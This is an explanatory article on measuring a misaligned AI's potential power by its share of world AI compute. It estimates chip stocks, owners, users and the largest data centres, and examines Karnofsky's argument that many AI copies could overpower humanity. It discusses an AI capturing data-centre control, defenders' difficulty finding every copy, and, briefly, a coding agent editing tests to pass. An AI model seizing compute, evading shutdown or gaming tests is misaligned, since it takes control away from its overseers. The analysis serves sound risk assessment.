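# Share of World Compute as a Measure of a Misaligned AI's Power

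## What compute share measures and why it is compared with troop strength

An actor's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that it controls. Modern AI systems run on specialised chips, most of them in large data centres, and an actor with more chips can run more AI at the same time. Some writers on AI risk treat compute share as a rough gauge of how powerful an AI system would be if it began to work against the people who built it. They compare it with troop strength because the number of chips an AI controls indicates how many copies of it can run at once, much as an army's headcount indicates how many people can fight at once, though the estimate from chips is looser.

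Some years ago, forecasters were measuring AI by the number of copies that could run. *Counting AGIs*, an essay of November 2024, collects several of their figures. In an interview, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, spoke of running 3 million copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 in parallel, and 30 million of GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" soon after AI reached human level, given the chips developers would have by then. Compute share is appealing largely because chips are easier to count than copies. Outsiders can rarely see how many copies of a model are running, but chip sales appear in company accounts and data centres draw a great deal of power.

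### Chips, weights and copies

Compute means computing capacity that can be used to train or run AI models. A hall full of Nvidia processors counts, but an office laptop does the same arithmetic too slowly for anyone to count it.

Chips differ in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion operations per second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion, so each one counts as about two-thirds of an H100e.

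The weights are the learned numbers in a trained model, and nobody can run a copy without them. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on a single large hard drive. Running a trained model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question, is called inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes two stages of inference. The chips first process the whole input at once and store intermediate results in memory. They then produce the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, reading the weights and the stored results again at every step.

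A copy is one running instance of a model working on its own task. For example, one session might repair a payroll program while another session of the same model drafts a letter. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) similarly define an agent as one continuously running session. Copies on the same machine can share a single set of weights, so the weights take up a fixed amount of memory and each copy adds a little more. The Belgian research institute imec reports in *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) that it tried to serve Kimi K3 on a test machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The machine's 1.5 terabytes of fast memory could hold the weights but left no room for the sessions' stored results. A machine with eight B300 chips and 2.3 terabytes served 16 sessions at once.

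A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In a minor case, a coding agent meant to write working programs might instead edit the tests so that broken programs pass. Compute share concerns how much a misaligned AI could do, not whether an AI is misaligned.

Effective compute is compute adjusted for how much useful work the software gets from each chip. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass instead of producing each token separately. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. A thousand chips using it therefore have the effective compute of 1,600 to 2,000 chips without it, though their H100e count does not change.

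### Owning, paying for, using and controlling a chip

Published figures on who "has" compute mix several relationships, such as owning and renting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a table of owners lists those chips under the cloud companies. Outside investors may also own part of a data centre that people associate with one technology company.

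A developer may pay for a chip without controlling how it is used. Cloud companies offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to their own customers, on chips in their own data centers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic pays for the chips that do this work, but before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. In either case, the developer may lack operational control, meaning that it could not move those chips to research. Epoch AI thinks that whether it counts such chips could change its estimates for the two developers by 10 to 25%.

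Control is the power to decide what a chip runs, and it is the only one of these relationships that matters for a misaligned AI. An AI that can start programs on a company's servers can run copies of itself there without owning or paying for any chips. But a model that answers customers' questions on a million chips may control none of them, because other people choose its tasks and can replace it. Those chips should not count as its troops unless it has some way to use them for its own ends. Control can also be partial or temporary. An intruder may run what it likes on a machine until the owner notices and cuts the power.

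A compute share measures how much of the world's compute an AI holds at one moment, but not how long the AI holds it. Cloud companies price compute by the chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. A single H100 running for a year supplies 8,760 chip-hours, and so do 8,760 H100s running for an hour. The total computation is the same. The larger group can run thousands of copies of the AI at once, but only for an hour. Similarly, an AI that held 1% of the world's chips for an afternoon would have the same share during that afternoon as one that held 1% for a year, but it would have far less time to use them.

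An AI that keeps all its chips in working order will still hold a shrinking share of world compute if it adds no more, because the total keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, so 160,000 H100e would be 1%. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, the same 160,000 H100e would be only about 0.3% a year later.

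### From a share to working capacity

The link between chips and the work an AI can do is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms:

**working capacity = world stock × share × copies per chip × quality of each copy**

World stock is the total number of H100e in operation, and multiplying it by the share gives the number the actor controls. Copies per chip is the number of copies each H100e can run at the same time. Quality is the amount of useful work one copy does in an hour relative to a standard worker, so it covers both skill and speed. The result is a number of standard workers.

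The imec measurement can be used to convert a share of compute into a rough number of workers. Epoch AI rates Nvidia chips of the B300's generation at roughly 2.5 H100e each, so imec's eight-chip machine comes to about 20 H100e. It ran 16 sessions, or 0.8 copies per H100e. At that rate, an actor with 1% of the end-2025 stock could run 128,000 copies of Kimi K3. If each copy did half the work of an experienced programmer, together they would do the work of 64,000 programmers. The one-half is an invented figure, and estimating the true value is much harder than counting chips.

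The number of copies of an AI that each chip can run varies widely. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates the output of one large model, Kimi K2.6, running on all 3.4 million of two recent kinds of Nvidia chip. Together, the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only about 500 million, a 40-fold difference, with inputs of 128,000 tokens, which are more like the long working sessions of agents. If every session ran at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed the analysis allows, each chip could serve about 170 sessions with the short inputs and about 4 with the long ones.

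The number of copies also depends on the choice of model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million copies of a top model could run at once on the memory shipped through 2027. On the same projected hardware, Li and Bye get about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. An actor can therefore run many more copies by switching to a more efficient model, though each copy can usually do less.

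H100e is also an imperfect unit because it counts peak operations per second, and during inference chips often sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two fleets with equal H100e may therefore support quite different numbers of copies, and the fleet with newer chips will tend to support more.

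A count of copies can favour a less capable model, as imec's tests show. A smaller model, GLM-5.2, ran 24 sessions on the eight-B200 machine that could not serve Kimi K3 at all, while K3 ran 16 sessions on the newer machine. GLM-5.2 solved 62.5% of a set of coding tasks and K3 solved 86.4%, though imec notes that the tasks may have been in K3's training data, which would inflate K3's score.

Quality also includes speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superhuman AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. Counting only the copies would miss the factor of 50. Quality can also be zero for some tasks. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* notes that humans can do many tasks that current AI cannot do with any amount of inference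 compute.

Compute share, then, is one factor out of four. When two actors are compared at the same moment the world stock cancels, which leaves

**capacity of A ÷ capacity of B = (ratio of shares) × (ratio of copies per chip) × (ratio of quality)**

The ratio of two sides' compute shares equals the ratio of their working capacities when both run equally good models equally efficiently, or when their advantages offset each other. Suppose an AI controls 1% of the world's compute and the people trying to stop it control 10%. If the AI runs twice as many copies on each chip, and each copy does five times as much useful work, the two sides can do the same amount of work. Advantages of that size are plausible. Epoch AI has found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that fall must come from cheaper hardware, but part of it comes from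 better models and software.

Two sides with equal working capacity may not have equal chances of winning. How the size of a force affects the outcome of a fight is a separate problem. Military theorists have approached it with Lanchester's laws, equations that relate the strength of two armies to their losses.

### Where the comparison with troops fits and where it fails

Compute, like an army, can be divided. A commander can send one battalion north and keep another in reserve, and an actor with many chips can use some on one problem and the rest on another. But there is a smallest useful unit, as imec's tests showed, because a machine needs room for the model's weights and some working memory to run even one copy.

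Compute is also easier to count than algorithms and most other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the reasons: large-scale AI work often needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place, computing power is easy to measure, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips.

An opponent can also capture compute. Someone who gains administrator access to a data centre takes control of working chips, much as an army might capture an enemy's guns and use them against it.

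Compute differs from troop strength in recruitment, because an army has to train every soldier, while a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives typical orders of magnitude of tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model and only a few dozen to run an instance of it. Each new copy is immediately as skilled as the last. It can also run day and night, for 168 hours a week, which is about as many hours as four full-time employees work.

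Unlike soldiers, chips can be switched off remotely by someone other than their user. They depend on electricity, cooling and network connections, and whoever runs the data centre can usually withdraw these or lock a user out.

Finally, compute can change sides more easily than troops can, because a chip runs whatever weights its controller loads, while a deserter may need persuading and retraining. A change of control can shift a share of compute from one side to the other within hours, without moving any chips. Commercial deals already transfer the use of large numbers of chips between rivals. For example, SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, has begun renting part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

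## Who holds the world's AI compute and where it stands

There is no public register of the world's AI chips, so calculating a share of world compute requires estimating the total first. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which estimates that 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. The largest owner had about 25% of that total, the largest user about 11%, and the largest known campus about 3%. Those figures limit how much compute a misaligned AI could have gained by taking over the chips one company owns, the chips one developer uses, or one site.

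### Counting the chips

Estimates of the world's AI compute start from chip sales, because chipmakers publish more about their sales than anyone publishes about which chips are running. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* adds up deliveries of chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI's method for estimating chip sales differs by company. For Nvidia, it starts with the revenue from AI computing that the company reports every quarter, divides that revenue among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price. For example, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from AI computing, and an H100 or the similar H200 cost about $28,000. If Nvidia had sold only those chips, it would have sold about 3.6 million. The actual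 calculation also accounts for the cheaper chips Nvidia sold in China and the first of its newer Blackwell generation.

Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the result. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so the model falls short of Huang's figures by a little under a million H100e, or about 5% of the world total.

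The other companies disclose less. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, and the price per chip from the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one disclosure of how many Trainium2 chips the company has deployed, and for Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total is probably more certain, because Nvidia's chips are the best documented and, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, supply over 66% of the capacity.

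Epoch AI's total includes retired chips. This should inflate the total only slightly, because AI chips last several years and companies bought most of them in the last two.

Chips also take time to start running after they are sold. Nvidia records a sale when its immediate customer takes delivery, and that customer is often a firm that assembles servers for someone else. The servers then have to reach a data centre and be installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and about 20 million by the end of December. About 16 million were therefore running at the end of December if chips take one quarter to start running after sale, or about 12 million if they take two.

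Every share depends on the lag chosen. A fleet of 1.6 million H100e is 10% of a world total of 16 million, but 13% of 12 million and 8% of 20 million. An electricity shortage could lengthen the lag, since chips stay in warehouses when the grid cannot power them.

Some older figures are lower because their data end earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, gives a total of just over 15 million H100e sold. That total is lower probably because the Nvidia data then ran only to October.

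By late 2026 the stock was much larger, though its size is less certain. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e. If sales have kept growing at that rate, chipmakers had sold a total of about 39 million H100e by the end of September 2026, and given the one-quarter lag, the same number will be running at the end of the year. Li's finding that compute grew 2.6-fold in a year implies a similar total of about 42 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, half of what the world bought in the last quarter of 2025.

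A third figure is harder to use because it may include chips that were not yet running. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large sites represented about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the AI compute then deployed. That implies a total of 44 million, but sales growth suggests that only about 25 million were in operation at mid-year, and some of the 60 sites were still under construction. A reasonable round figure for the end of 2026 is 40 million. With that total, a holder that had 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and added nothing would have 4% a year later.

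### Who owns the chips

Most of the world's AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the few companies with very large fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter, and Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to its own TPU chips. Meta owned roughly a tenth, which leaves about 35% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined.

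The rest belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to Chinese companies, to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX), and to many buyers not named in *AI Chip Owners*, the Epoch AI database behind these estimates.

The ownership data count chips sold, while other estimates count chips in operation, so the two are easy to mix up. Google owned about 5 million of the 20 million H100e sold, or about 4 million of the 16 million in operation, which is 25% in both cases. Dividing the 5 million by the 16 million would wrongly give 31%. The five hyperscalers' 71% share comes to about 11.4 million of the 16 million H100e in operation.

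Shares of compute also depend on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. The hyperscalers own 71% of world compute, and Epoch AI also estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world total. These figures can both be right because developers rent many of their chips from the hyperscalers, and because Google and Meta use many of their own chips for work that has little to do with chatbots, such as choosing which advertisements and posts to show people.

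### Who uses them

Epoch AI estimates how much compute is used by five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Three of them, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, are now parts of larger companies. The figures cover research, training and inference in December 2025. Each range has an estimated 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Median as share of 16 million |
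|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |
| Total of the medians | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the large ones, because the company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power capacity into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server's other equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of Blackwells comes to about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's mix of old and new chips averages roughly 900 H100e per megawatt.

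A second method estimates OpenAI's compute from its spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the rate of spending at the end of the year by the going price of a chip-hour gives 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the estimate from power. The two methods share few assumptions, so their agreement is good evidence for both estimates. They agree less well for the end of 2024, for which spending implies 506,000 H100e and power only 384,000.

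The evidence for Anthropic's figure is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and a company may misjudge a rival's capacity or have reasons to understate it. The memo's figure would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, and that Anthropic may pay less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's. The number of chips at known sites also supports a total above a million.

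It is hard to estimate how much compute Google DeepMind and Meta have for frontier AI because Google and Meta also use their chips for other work. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for paying companies. Outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that Meta split its chips about equally between frontier AI and recommending content. These figures are so rough that DeepMind may have had much less compute than OpenAI or much more.

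The five medians add up to 38% of the chips in operation if the total is 16 million, or 51% if it is 12 million. Smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and makers of image, biology and robotics systems probably use much of the rest.

No single developer had close to a majority of the world's compute on any of these estimates. If a misaligned AI had taken over every chip that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, others would still have controlled about 89% of the world's compute, roughly eight times as much as the AI. Most of that compute would have been in use for other work, and some of its owners might not have helped to stop the AI.

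### The largest sites

An intruder may gain control of one site without gaining the rest of a developer's fleet, so the size of single sites matters too. For its list of large data centres, Epoch AI estimates capacity partly from satellite pictures. The cooling equipment visible outside a building indicates how much power the chips inside can draw, and company statements help to establish which chips they are. Epoch AI's list gives these as the ten largest known sites at the end of 2025:

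| Site | Owner | Main users at the time | H100e | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 470,000 | 2.9% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 | 2.3% |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | 280,000 | 1.8% |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | 280,000 | 1.8% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 250,000 | 1.6% |
| Madison Mega Site | Amazon | Anthropic | 210,000 | 1.3% |
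| New Albany | Google | not stated | 210,000 | 1.3% |
| Goodyear | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 210,000 | 1.3% |
| Temple | Meta | Meta | 170,000 | 1.1% |
| Project Osmium | Microsoft | OpenAI | 150,000 | 0.9% |
| All ten | | | 2,600,000 | 16% |

The New Carlisle campus is the main part of Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of data centres for Anthropic. It held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI has also given a rounded figure of 500,000 H100e for its capacity. The two Colossus centres in Memphis, Tennessee, together held about 550,000 H100e. The New Carlisle campus and the Colossus pair therefore each had about 3% of world compute.

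A data centre with 3% of the world's AI compute can supply a large part of one developer's compute. New Carlisle supplied about two-fifths of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and the Colossus centres supplied nearly all of SpaceXAI's. OpenAI's compute was more spread out, and Abilene, which OpenAI alone used, held only about 14% of it.

The sites have grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100e. That is just under 4% of the world's current stock of 40 million, though it would have been 9% of the stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world's stock has grown at about the same pace, so the largest site has tripled in size while its share has stayed at about 3 or 4%.

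The ten largest sites may hold a slightly bigger share of the world's AI compute than before. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus, Abilene and a site at Cedar Rapids would each have about a million H100e by the end of the year. Those three, Colossus 2 at its November size and the next six sites would together hold about 7.8 million H100e, or 20% of a world total of 40 million. Construction often runs late, so the actual share could be lower. There may also be large sites that outsiders haven't identified. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch AI's data, showed 76 operating sites and 20 under construction in November 2026. Epoch AI says the sites it tracks cover only a minority of the world's AI compute.

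### Which countries the chips are in

The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. If the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 had the same distribution, about 11.5 million were in the United States and 1.6 million in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the 2025 shares at around 75% for the United States and less than 5% for the European Union. It adds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle campus.

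China's figure is the least certain of the large ones. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. American export rules bar many advanced chips from China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute, 4% of the world's operating total, and more than the New Carlisle campus held. Outsiders do not know where most of the smuggled compute is.

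Known Chinese sites are small by American standards. Only three of the 60 or so largest sites in the world are in China, according to Liang. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips. It has about 81,000 H100e, half a per cent of the end-2025 world total, and draws 170 megawatts. OpenAI's fleet gets nearly twice as many H100e per megawatt.

Whoever controls a chip may be based in a different country from the chip itself. American hyperscalers build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent computing capacity outside China. Stargate UAE, one of the largest planned sites, will be in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 will own it, and it will run OpenAI's work. The Emirati government, G42 or OpenAI could order it shut down, and they might disagree about whether to do so.

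### How growth dilutes a fixed holding

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In such a year a fixed holding loses two-thirds of its share. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year, then

**share after *t* years = starting share ÷ *g*ᵗ**

To keep its share when the stock triples, an actor must add two new H100e in a year for every one it already has.

Published growth rates differ partly because they measure different things. Emberson's figure of 3.3-fold a year is for the whole stock of compute, while You's 2.5-fold is for chipmakers' quarterly sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the growth of the stock will slow towards that rate. A fixed holding would then lose 60% of its share each year instead of two-thirds.

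Colossus 1 had about 280,000 H100e in both November 2025 and May 2026, when SpaceXAI rented it to Anthropic. If it has not changed since, its share of world compute will have fallen from 1.8% at the end of 2025 to 0.7% at the end of 2026. A data center's share can fall even while it expands. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to grow by nearly three-quarters between December 2025 and June 2026, to 820,000 H100e, but that is only about 2% of a world total of 40 million, down from 2.9%.

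A fixed fleet's share of the world's capacity to run agents falls faster than its share of raw compute. At the rates Li measured, after a year the fleet would keep 38% of its share of raw compute but only about 22% of its share of agent capacity.

The leading developers' compute has so far grown faster than the world's. OpenAI went from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, a 4.5-fold increase while the world's compute tripled, so its share rose by about half. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple example of what would happen if this continued. If Anthropic and OpenAI together started with 20% of world compute and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, their joint share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Long before that point, the rate at which the whole industry can make chips would limit the two companies.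 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's spending on compute as growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

A misaligned AI's share of world compute therefore depends heavily on whether it can get new chips. The share held by a fixed set of stolen machines would fall by more than half each year, but an AI that kept its influence over a developer's whole fleet would gain chips whenever the developer bought more. Building its own data centres would be slow. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years, and at 2.5-fold annual growth the world's stock increases more than sixfold in that time. A site designed to hold 3% of today's compute would open with less than half of one per cent of the world's total.

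### Fewer places to capture and fewer to guard

Concentration helps an intruder because each successful break-in yields more compute. An intruder who took control of New Carlisle at the end of 2025 would have gained 470,000 H100e. Getting that much from owners with 1,000 each would have taken 470 successful break-ins. An intruder with administrator rights over everything Google owns would have a quarter of the world's compute. We can't tell from chip counts whether any one set of credentials gives that much access, and a well-run company would try to prevent it.

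Concentration also helps defenders. Staff at five companies could in principle shut down 71% of the world's AI compute, and the US government has legal authority over the roughly 72% located in the United States. Ten campuses held 16% of the total at the end of 2025, and ten are few enough to guard closely. Large sites also attract human enemies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the Iranian military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure, including Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI projects will have 2 million H100e by the start of 2028.

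Concentration is less useful to defenders who must find every copy of an AI. If the five hyperscalers had switched off everything they owned at the end of 2025, about 4.6 million H100e would still have been running elsewhere, more than two and a half times what OpenAI used. The eight-chip machine on which imec ran 16 sessions of Kimi K3 counts as about 20 H100e, so that equals about 230,000 such machines. The smuggled chips in China would be among the hardest to search, because their owners already hide them from one government.

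Operators who switch off a large site also lose its compute. If Anthropic had lost New Carlisle at the end of 2025, it would have had about 60% of its chips left to serve customers, continue its research and run whatever AI systems it trusted to help with the emergency. This loss would give operators reason to hesitate before cutting off chips in use, and the delay would give more time to an AI that had spread through a developer's busiest sites.

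## One developer's chips counted as a workforce

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10.9% of the 16 million in operation. If an AI controlled all of those chips and used them only to run copies of itself, the copies could do as much work as about 44 million people on middling assumptions. Other defensible assumptions give figures as low as 1 million or as high as 1.5 billion. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much text each copy has to keep in context and how many tokens an AI needs to do an hour of human work. Very little comes from uncertainty about the number of chips.

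### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made a well-known count of this kind in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that enough copies of an AI with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity, whereas other writers had warned about an AI far more intelligent than any human.

He imagined that the first such AI would arrive around 2036 and could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. To estimate how much computing it would need, he adapted figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which were based partly on comparisons with the human brain. Training the AI would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.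 The computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces.

Karnofsky regarded this as a starting point. The copies could earn money, rent more chips, and research how to run more copies on each chip. Humans might switch off the servers, but he thought a large population of AIs would probably find somewhere safe to run, such as property that human allies had rented for them. To people who expect rival AIs to keep one another in check, he replied that this would not help if the AIs cooperated against humans: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." Comparing totals this way only works if the copies are all on the same side.

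His calculation starts from an amount of computing, so converting it to a number of chips requires an assumption about how long the training takes. To perform 10³⁰ operations in a year, a developer would need 16 million H100e running continuously at full speed, which equals the whole world stock at the end of 2025. To finish in 100 days, a common length for large training runs, it would need 58 million H100e. It could then run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

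### Objections to the count

Critics have questioned almost every step. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual economic output. Prices should fall a long way by 2036, but Karnofsky himself noted that 10³⁰ was about ten times Cotra's central estimate of what would be available by then. The objection makes 2036 look early, but it doesn't change the number of copies, because a developer that managed the training would have had that much computing to use.

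Another reader asked how a developer that had spent nearly its whole budget on training could afford to run many copies. A company that owns its chips can reuse them once training ends, but one that rents, as OpenAI does for nearly all of its chips, has to keep paying. Karnofsky answered that if investors had paid for a speculative project, they would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked. He added that as computing became cheaper, someone would soon be able to afford both the training and the copies.

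The computing power needed to run each AI is very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Using 10¹⁵ without changing the training figure cuts the count to about 30 million. Karnofsky defended his choice by saying that he had picked figures for an AI that arrives early, and that using Cotra's central figures for both training and running would give a higher total.

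Critics also doubted that anyone could put so many workers to use quickly. A manager who suddenly received a million new staff would have to write their job descriptions and decide who reported to whom. New products need factories, trials and regulators' approval, and more office workers do little to speed those up. The critic who argued this at greatest length still found an AI takeover plausible, and thought the argument for it did not need such large numbers.

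Another argument is that counts based on one training run are too low. A company whose AI could replace skilled staff would earn more per chip than any other cloud customer, so it could outbid all of them. Its AI might soon run on most of the world's chips. Much of the world's compute is already committed under long-term contracts, which would slow this down.

### What has changed since 2022

Known training runs are still far smaller than Karnofsky assumed. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one two-thousandth of his 10³⁰. By his method, that much computing would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. But Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training runs would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030, six years before his date.

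A developer's fleet is now also much larger than a single training run requires. At full speed, OpenAI's chips could perform more than 200 times as many operations in a year as Grok 4's training took. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research, which includes training. In 2024, a larger share went to research, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. The size of a training run is therefore a poor guide to how many copies a developer could run.

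Forecasters can also now measure how much computing power a model needs to run, by testing how many tokens real chips produce with real models. If every chip worked at full speed, OpenAI's fleet could run about 34 million copies at Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second per copy, or 3.4 million at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. Neither count allows for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory.

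### From chips to working hours

Epoch AI worked through the conversion for OpenAI in October 2025. It thought at the time that OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100e to run its models. It divided the operations those chips could realistically perform in a day by the operations GPT-5 needs per token, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for companies that build on OpenAI's models, that comes to about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

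Epoch AI then had to convert tokens into human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, so an eight-hour day of thinking comes to about 240,000 tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would match the thinking of 80 million people. But an AI may use many more tokens than a person to do the same job. METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete, has timed people on software tasks and given the same tasks to AI. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour the work took a person. At that rate, OpenAI could match the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

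The median of 7 million workers conflicts with two other statements. Epoch AI's abstract for the same work gives "tens of millions". The text also describes a brain-based estimate of 100,000 workers as about 500 times smaller than its own, but 7 million is only 70 times as many. Both statements would fit a median of about 50 million, which may have come from an earlier draft.

The same method works with newer figures:

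**person-equivalents = H100e × tokens per second per H100e × 86,400 ÷ (tokens per hour of human work × hours in a working day)**

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, and the chips can work through all of them.

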